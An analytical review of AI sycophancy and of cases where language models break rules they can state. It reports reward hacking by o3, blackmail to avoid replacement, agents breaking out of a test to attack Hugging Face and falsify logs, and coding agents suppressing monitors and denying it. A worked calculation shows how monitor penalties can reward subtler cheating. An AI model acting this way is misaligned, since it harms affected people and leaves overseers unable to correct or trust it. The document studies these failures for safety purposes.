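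Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, also reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but includes a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. A model trained out of sycophancy can learn to disappoint people just as mechanically.

Models from different developers differ greatly in how often they go along with claims they should challenge. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 3,298 messages to each of 14 models. Every message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The rate at which models went along with the claim when they should have objected ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent.

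They then placed a paragraph about the user before each message, much as a chatbot with a memory might. This raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user. These users were invented, and a real chatbot's memory has more gaps, so the figures don't show the rate in practice.

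Models also gave in more often to people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the most receptive users.

Scores like these depend on how the researchers word their prompts and who judges the answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also cites the objection that researchers usually rely on an automated judge without checking it against people's opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their automated judge, which agreed with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that sycophancy was low on average and that more sycophantic answers tended to be less truthful. But one automated judge scored sycophancy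 and truthfulness at the same time, so some of the link may come from the judge.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people associate one part of sycophancy, excitement, with good qualities, but not another part, obsequiousness. If users reward enthusiasm and dislike grovelling, approval training would probably teach a model the kind of flattery they like.

### How much of this comes from approval

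The GPT-4o episode makes it tempting to blame approval for all of this. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that explanation on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, shared the user's stated opinion, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. These are the averages across the three models:

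| | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Shares the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned from example answers.

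Approval may still have influenced the models indirectly, because larger models already trained on people's preferences wrote many of those example answers. Yang and colleagues say they can't measure this influence. Their models also learned from fixed sets of answers, whereas a model that learns from the users it is talking to can find out who is easy to please, as Llama did.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preference judgements. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This was often reasonable, because the user was right. But when a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Alignment, which samples people from five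 countries to study their values, they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. What a model learns from approval therefore depends partly on who is approving and what they think they have been asked to do.

Developers can also introduce flattery while trying to teach something better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking schemes for values such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each of 20 such schemes, and on each of 20 that favoured the opposite value. Models trained on the first set went along with dubious claims 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the second set. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20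 values picked at random gave mixed results.

### Raising a model from its first lesson

If models pick up bad habits this early, a correction at the end of training comes late. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) call the usual correction "putting lipstick on a pig". Pretraining gives a model nearly all of its knowledge and patterns of reasoning, along with whatever values are in the text. Later training covers up those values, and a clever prompt or careless retraining can expose them. Aydin and colleagues want to put the right values into the pretraining text from the start.

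A model normally learns from millions of authors and can imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues would first give all the training text a single point of view, by presenting each text as something that one continuing "I" has come across. *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with this "I" mentioning that he is reading *Moby Dick* today. They hope the model would come to act as this "I" by default. Its knowledge and values would then belong to the same character, making it harder to use one without the other.

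The texts would also describe how the "I" learned something and what it thought about what it learned. An encyclopedia article on forestry might be rewritten as an afternoon with a kind grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and why one should take care of it. In other texts, the "I" would be a pupil, a friend or a member of a family. The model would learn to predict scripted conversations, since a network that has just started training can't hold one itself.

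Finally, Aydin and colleagues would put the training text in order, whereas developers usually shuffle it. Training would begin with simple definitions of honesty, go on to historical cases of corruption, and leave difficult dilemmas in journalism or medicine until later.

Aydin and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the values before training begins, although nobody would have to write them out as explicit rules if the stories conveyed them well enough. A raised model may not adapt easily for companies that want to build many different products on it. Existing language models would have to rewrite an enormous amount of text. Aydin and colleagues also accept that the method may not solve alignment by itself, and suggest it as an extra layer of protection.

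The article makes an argument and reports no experiment. For experimental support, it cites a 2023 paper by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who used human preferences during pretraining. Aydin and colleagues describe that work as an encouraging first attempt. Yang and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence for and against the proposal. The habits their models had after training on example answers mostly lasted to the end, which suggests that earlier training matters. But SmolLM3 also had a stage between pretraining and the example answers, after which it abandoned correct answers only 24.5 per cent of the time. Training on the example answers then raised the rate to 53.4 per cent, so a good habit from an early stage didn't last through the next one.

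The rewriting is a weak point in the plan because a model that has learned to please people may carry some of that into the stories it writes. Aydin and colleagues argue that today's models can safely act as teachers because nobody would be trying to trick them while they worked, but a model can be sycophantic without an attacker. Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern of activity inside each network that goes with agreeing with the user, then checked which training texts activated it most. Texts about personas tended to score high, as did subjective ones with named people and words such as "glad" and "pleased". A high score doesn't prove that a text teaches flattery, but a story about an afternoon with a kind grandfather would probably resemble these texts.

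### What an upbringing is worth later

Approval training gives a model no direct reason to keep a norm when nobody will notice. Raising might do better, because the stories could include temptations that nobody sees. The article's examples don't do this. In one, the grandfather says that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the "I" agrees at once. In another, a scientist falsifies data, loses his good name and harms public trust. Both lessons give the reader a reason to care about s, the sanction, but only the harm to public trust has much to do with c.

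Even with better stories, the model would only learn to predict what a decent "I" does, and Byrnes's objection to raising a predictor also applies here. If the "I" returns a lost wallet in 999 stories out of 1,000, the model will predict that it returns the wallet.

That expectation can still work like an internal cost if developers later train the model on reward. They often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If β (beta) is the strength of that penalty and a breach earns g more than good conduct, full training leads to

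odds of a breach afterwards = odds before × exp(g/β)

If the starting odds of keeping the wallet are 1 to 999 and β is 1, the model keeps it about 2 per cent of the time with a gain of 3 and 96 per cent of the time with a gain of 10. The model is equally likely to keep the wallet or not when the gain g is β × ln 999, or about 6.9, so the upbringing has the same effect as an internal penalty of 6.9 for keeping it.

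Better stories raise the internal penalty of 6.9 only slowly. If they made a breach a thousand times rarer, the penalty would only double, to 13.8. It also depends on β, which the later trainers choose, and reducing β to 0.1 would cut the penalty from 6.9 to 0.69. By this calculation, even a very good upbringing protects the model only as far as the later trainers want to preserve its effects. Aydin and colleagues hope that values mixed in with everything the model knows would be harder to remove than this formula implies. Researchers could test this by raising a model as they propose, putting it through Williams and colleagues' training, and checking whether it still advised the vulnerable 2 per cent properly.

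### Rules that a program can check

Nobody can easily tell which values a model has absorbed from millions of stories. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) therefore propose supplementing the upbringing with a list of ethical properties that a program can check. Each property has a priority, which in their example is 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for respecting autonomy, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy.

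To compare two actions, the program counts how many properties each one violates at the highest priority level. If the counts are equal, it moves down a level. It chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. If an attacker asks where somebody is, a true answer violates the protection of life and a false one violates truthfulness. Protection of life has priority 100, above truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie. Nobody had to write an exception that permits lying to attackers, and the program still records the lie as a violation. If the two actions are equal at every level, the program reports that it can't decide, and a person can add a property or a new lesson.

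The program checks whether an action endangers life, but not how many lives it endangers. Suppose one action endangers a hundred people and another endangers one person and requires a lie. The program treats the two as equally dangerous to life. If they don't differ in any other way, it ranks the first action higher because the second requires a lie. Drechsler and Plump mention that later versions could measure the amount of risk.

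They also allow strict rules, such as non-discrimination, which outrank every ordinary property. As the program works now, it would let somebody die rather than save them by a discriminatory choice, because protecting life is not a strict rule.

Drechsler and Plump have written a C program that makes the comparison, but haven't used it to train a model. They suggest using its results to produce training examples, block bad actions or decide what the model should learn next. Rules could also cover sequences of actions, for instance that a person must authorise a dangerous action beforehand.

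A rule that blocks an action, like those in Baxter's list of forbidden acts, doesn't need any internal penalty in the network, but it does need an accurate description of the action. Drechsler and Plump accept that their program can't tell whether a sentence is manipulative, so that label has to come from something else. A false claim about a booking would be easy to label as a lie, but a remark about the weather in New York might pass, as it did with the second language model in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If the program's verdicts were also used as rewards, training would encourage more remarks of that kind.

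### Giving a machine its freedom in stages

In *Raising AI*, Chirag Shah (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, takes a different lesson from parenting. He is mainly concerned with how much freedom people should give a machine at each stage, and he proposes three stages. In Conformity, the machine can do little and follows strict rules. In Consultation, people explain their rules and negotiate over them as the machine's abilities broaden. In Collaboration, it has surpassed people in some areas and works with them as a partner. The book sets out a nine-year plan for getting there.

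Shah thinks rules alone fail once a machine is good enough at pursuing its goal. He recounts a story, which may have been a simulation or only a thought experiment, about a military drone that attacked its operator because he could veto its strikes. When its designers penalised this, it destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it.

The same story is a problem for his stages. If a machine pursues some goal hard enough to get around its operator, and can tell that good behaviour will bring it more freedom, it has a reason to behave well until it gets that freedom. People supervising it closely can't distinguish it from a machine that cares about the rules. A teenager might behave well for the same reason, but her parents have known her for years and can usually guess what she wants.

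Stages would be safer if each step depended on how the machine behaved when it believed nobody was checking, as well as on what it could do. People could also increase its freedom gradually and keep the ability to take it back. This gets harder in the last stage, when the machine knows more than its supervisors about some of the work and they may not recognise a breach.

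## Language models that know the rule and break it

People have to notice a breach before they can disapprove of it. Language models sometimes make breaches easier to notice than a child or a household robot would, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. In tests and real incidents since 2025, some models have done things they described as forbidden, either in that reasoning or when questioned afterwards. Young children do something similar when they say that people should share stickers equally and then keep most of their own.

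### Cheating on tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the clearest early evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, gave models programming and research tasks that a program scored automatically. Several models got very high scores by tampering with the scoring or by finding the expected answer instead of working it out. Collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The models received no reward during these tests, so they probably learned to cheat in training, where high scores did bring reward.

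Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI model. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks and in at least 30 per cent on another. On one task it cheated in every run. In the second set, the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have prompted the cheating. The true rates could be higher, because when METR compared its two methods of detecting cheating on another model's runs, each missed some cases that the other had found.

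After o3 planned one of these cheats, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably claimed that its cheating was what the user wanted.

The researchers then added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR expects that o3 could tell this scenario was contrived.

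People who did the same tasks earned more money for better scores, so they had a reason to cheat too. METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and they occasionally used them.

A model might treat such a task as a puzzle in which any solution counts. That would explain some of the cheating, but not why o3 cheated after being told not to. However, the researchers questioned o3 after it had made its plan, so its answer of "no" shows that it could recognise the cheat when asked, but not that it had considered the question while planning.

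### Blackmail despite a prohibition

Nobody got hurt in those tests, but in a study Anthropic published in June 2025, breaking a norm would have harmed someone if the situation had been real. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reproduces Anthropic's highlights, the researchers placed 16 models from several developers in imaginary companies. The models had harmless business goals and could read sensitive information and send emails without asking. Then either a newer version was going to replace them, or the company changed its plans in a way that conflicted with their goals.

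In the best-known scenario, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model reads emails suggesting that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal.

In one version of the blackmail test, Anthropic reported blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some models wrote beforehand that blackmail was unethical and then argued that the situation required it. Explicitly telling the models not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less frequent but came nowhere near stopping it.

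These rates are a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary offices, because the researchers deliberately removed nearly every harmless way out. A more worrying result is that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This looks like watched compliance, since a model that suspects a test has reason to think it is being watched. But the two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways, because they were grouped by what the model wrote, not assigned at random.

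### What forbidden cheating teaches

METR and Anthropic had tested finished models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid described what happens while a model learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked.

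Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the program in 12 per cent of cases. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well aligned in about half of its answers.

In another version, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

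MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the model learns what kind of agent it is. In many of its pretraining texts, people who break one rule tend to break others, so rewarding the model for forbidden cheating makes it more like those people in general. Rewarding it for permitted cheating has much less of this effect, because decent people also do what they are allowed to do.

Invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent chance of acting as a rule-breaker and a 99 per cent chance of acting as a decent agent. A rule-breaker cheats 90 per cent of the time whatever its instructions. A decent agent cheats 1 per cent of the time when cheating is forbidden and 80 per cent of the time when it is allowed. If training works roughly like Bayes' rule, rewarding one forbidden cheat raises the chance that the model acts as a rule-breaker to 48 per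 cent, and rewarding a second raises it to 99 per cent. Rewarding ten permitted cheats instead raises it only to about 3 per cent.

The benefit of permission is hard to explain if cheating is just a habit that spreads, so that a model rewarded for one shortcut goes on to take others. The model with permission was also rewarded for cheating, so its habit should have spread as well. Permission also shouldn't have helped much if training on these tasks simply weakened the model's good behaviour.

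The model with permission may have learned to misbehave only when the instructions allow it, and this is harder to rule out. It would then look harmless in any test that left out the permission. Researchers could check this by adding the same permission to tasks unrelated to programming. If the model then began to sabotage those tasks, it would have learned when to misbehave, and its good conduct without the permission would be less reassuring.

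The proposed mechanism resembles one explanation of the forbidden-toy experiment, which is that a child infers what she likes from her own behavior. It also suggests that the worst teacher is one who forbids an act and rewards it anyway. For instance, a family might forbid its robot to open letters, then thank it for always knowing when the bills are due, which it learned by opening them.

Approval training afterwards fixed only part of the problem. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled this training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

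### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that had broken out of a test attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, which measures hacking skill and is called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and was told that no other method would count. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't be used to break in.

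OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

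The agents generally recognised the boundary. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described their own or other agents' actions as unintended, and found none that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Most of the agents joined the attack because they thought it would help them pass the test. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the program that would score them, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping the other agents or the group. An agent could have several motives. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

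The agents had poor reason to think it was allowed just because others were doing it, and Heyes's evidence suggests that people also confuse what others do with what is allowed. The agents copied one another, but they also shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, apologised for false alarms and assigned one another work. Some risked their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. One agent that had promised to do this tried to put it off, and another urged it to keep its promise. The first agent apparently decided to go ahead, partly out of "fairness".

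So the agents responded to social pressure, but it was pressure from other agents to cheat. An OpenAI researcher said the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain part of this. METR did not investigate this possibility.

Much less is known about the agents that stayed out. Many of the 500 or so that exchanged messages but didn't attack were not active at the time, so they can't all be counted as refusing. A better figure comes from 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them joined, so at most 53 did not. The investigators describe only one agent that declined altogether on ethical grounds, after recognising another agent's activity as malicious. A small number kept to their own tasks, perhaps for reasons unrelated to ethics.

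Some agents that took part still limited what they did. One continued the attack but avoided actions that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but consulted the other agents first. It dropped the idea after one of them objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack too.

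Participation rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours of one agent showing that the attack could work. The rules stayed the same, but an agent could now hope to gain more, and more of the others were already involved. The timing can't separate the effects of these two changes.

None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators found that between three and six considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, or saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Others posted reports on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

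The agents also expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, but this did not make them follow the rules. At least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in altering the record, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which seemed to be small experiments. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. When they reasoned about hiding things, they mostly considered how to avoid detection by automatic checks, and rarely by people.

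The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR can't rule out that it misled them, and they had no time to check its count of motives in detail, so the quotations are more reliable than the counts. OpenAI's own report can't make up for this, because it contains almost no verbatim reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

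The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to open their most serious incidents to inquiry into the motives behind the conduct and where those motives came from.

### A cancelled release and newer tests

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done.

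Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A missing file or a missing permission can keep an agent from finishing a task, and training that rewards only finished tasks doesn't distinguish between the two.

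OpenAI intends to look for the cause of the deception and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Rewarding a model for honest reports requires someone to know what it did.

In September, OpenAI began publishing accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour, starting with six reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. An October report describes two coding agents that weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) sets out their reasoning.

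In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, an office messaging service. The agent sensibly decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, but then reversed its decision and had them suppressed. It told the researcher that no messages had been sent, which was true, but didn't mention the suppressed alerts.

In the second case, an agent had instructions never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work on to a helper, it softened the instruction to "as appropriate", and both of them took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether such agents fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

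Newer models seem to respond better to clear rules. In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether an agent will leave its sandbox, the closed environment it is meant to work in, when something useful lies outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or gained or tried to gain access, in 21 to 32 per cent of more than 1,700 scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. That share fell to about 2 per cent or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

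This is very different from o3, which cheated about as often when explicitly told not to. The two tests used different models and different temptations, so we can't tell what caused the difference. Anthropic's researchers think extra training against breaking rules may be a main reason its newest models do better than slightly older ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

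Models from different companies also still differ widely in how often they hack rewards. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan that found rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A capable model therefore need not knowingly break rules at a high rate, at least when a tester can detect the breach.

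### Four explanations of a knowing breach

Most of these models had no justification that the people affected would accept, unlike the robot that breaks one norm to keep a more important one. Several things could still lead a model to break a rule it can state.

**The norm has little weight.** The internal cost c in the compliance inequality is then close to zero. Such a model breaks the rule even for a small gain, and reminding it changes little. o3's indifference to instructions fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by gradually reducing the gain from cheating and seeing whether o3 still cheated when it gained almost nothing. More disapproval would restrain such a model only through p × s. The model would behave better where people could see it, and it would have a reason to hide its other violations.

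**The model judges that the norm doesn't apply.** If so, a clear statement of what the rule covers should prevent most breaches, including unobserved ones. In Siren, the breach rate fell from between 21 and 32 per cent to about 2 per cent after such a statement, which suggests that many agents had not known, or had not decided, where the boundary was. But the statement might also have made them suspect a test.

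A model can also misread a rule because the misreading is convenient. If its misreadings were honest, it should make mistakes in both directions, sometimes holding back from useful things it was allowed to do. Researchers could test this by giving a model some ambiguous rules where the strict reading would help it finish its task and others where the loose reading would. If it always chose the reading that helped, it would be using the ambiguity as an excuse. The false denial in OpenAI's second case also suggests an excuse rather than an honest mistake, unless the agent had lost track of what its helper had done.

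Disapproval helps most when the model's mistake was an honest misreading, but it has to come with an explanation. As Turing saw, a penalty alone carries little information, and the model might learn from it to avoid the user's questions.

**The task outweighs the norm.** The norm has some weight in the model's choice, but the gain g is larger. Breaches should become more common as the gain rises and rarer when there is an honest way to succeed. The Hugging Face agents fit this explanation best. They recognised the boundary, a few held back from particular acts, and most joined when the attack began to look useful. One could repeat the test and give full marks to any agent that showed its task was impossible. If the cheating largely stopped, the unreachable score had been driving it.

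A heavier sanction could outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, but only if the agents expected it to follow the breach itself. The Hugging Face agents expected a check on their record, and many of them became interested in changing the record. Reducing what an agent gains by breaking the rule is safer because it leaves the agent with no breach to hide.

**The stated norm never guided action.** A model may learn to answer questions about conduct in one part of its training and learn how to act in another. METR notes that its tests probably looked more like the training in which models pursue high scores than the training in which they learn to follow people's wishes. MacDiarmid's model also behaved well in conversation but badly as an agent. On this explanation, o3's "no" and its cheating come from separate habits that have little effect on each other.

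Researchers could test this explanation by training a model to give better answers about cheating and seeing whether it cheats less. They could also identify which of the network's internal activations occur when it answers such a question, and check whether the same ones occur while it cheats. OpenAI plans to probe its agents' activations in a similar way. The explanation fits the Hugging Face agents less well, because they brought up the boundary themselves while deciding what to do, and this changed what a few of them did.

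If a language model knows a rule but breaks it, disapproving of what it says would improve only what it says. It would condemn cheating more eloquently but still cheat as much as before. Disapproving of its conduct could work, but only for conduct that somebody sees.

Different breaches by the same model may have different causes. The evidence so far doesn't show how common each cause is, because nearly all of it consists of what models wrote about themselves and how often they broke rules in situations that varied in several ways at once.

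### Punishing the cheating that shows

Developers can try to discourage cheating by having a second model look for it and subtracting reward whenever it finds some. METR warned in 2025 that this might teach models to hide their cheating.

Suppose a cheat gains a model 3 and the penalty is 10. The second model, the monitor, catches 90 per cent of clumsy cheats and 10 per cent of subtle ones. Without the penalty, both kinds gain 3, so the model has no reason to bother with subtlety. With the penalty, they are worth

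clumsy cheat: 3 − 0.9 × 10 = −6

subtle cheat: 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2

while honest work gains nothing extra. Training therefore removes the clumsy cheats and encourages the subtle ones. The developers could raise the penalty to 40, and a subtle cheat would then be worth −1. But if the model found a cheat that the monitor caught only 5 per cent of the time, this would be worth 3 − 0.05 × 40 = 1. The heavier penalty works only until the model gets better at hiding.

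The warning has some experimental support. METR cites work by OpenAI in which training models not to exploit a task sometimes led them to cheat in cleverer ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. METR's researchers want more experiments on this.

They suggest that when the monitor finds a cheat, developers should fix the scoring so that the cheat no longer works, instead of punishing the model. The model would then gain nothing from either clumsy or subtle versions of the cheat. This takes more work and doesn't address loopholes that nobody has found, but it doesn't train the model to deceive the monitor.

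o3's cheating was easy to find partly because o3 described it openly. If training had removed the descriptions and left the cheating, its record would have looked much better. A low rate in a late-2026 test has the same ambiguity. To resolve it, testers need temptations where they know independently what the model did, and where the model has no sign that anyone will check. The second condition is hard to meet with models that are good at recognising tests.

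The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it mentions is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may never have learned to account for anyone judging it. If that is right, investigators could read the agents' reasoning about the boundary because nobody had penalised it. A developer who penalised every mention of cheating in a model's reasoning might soon find fewer mentions, and would lose the best evidence of why the model cheats.
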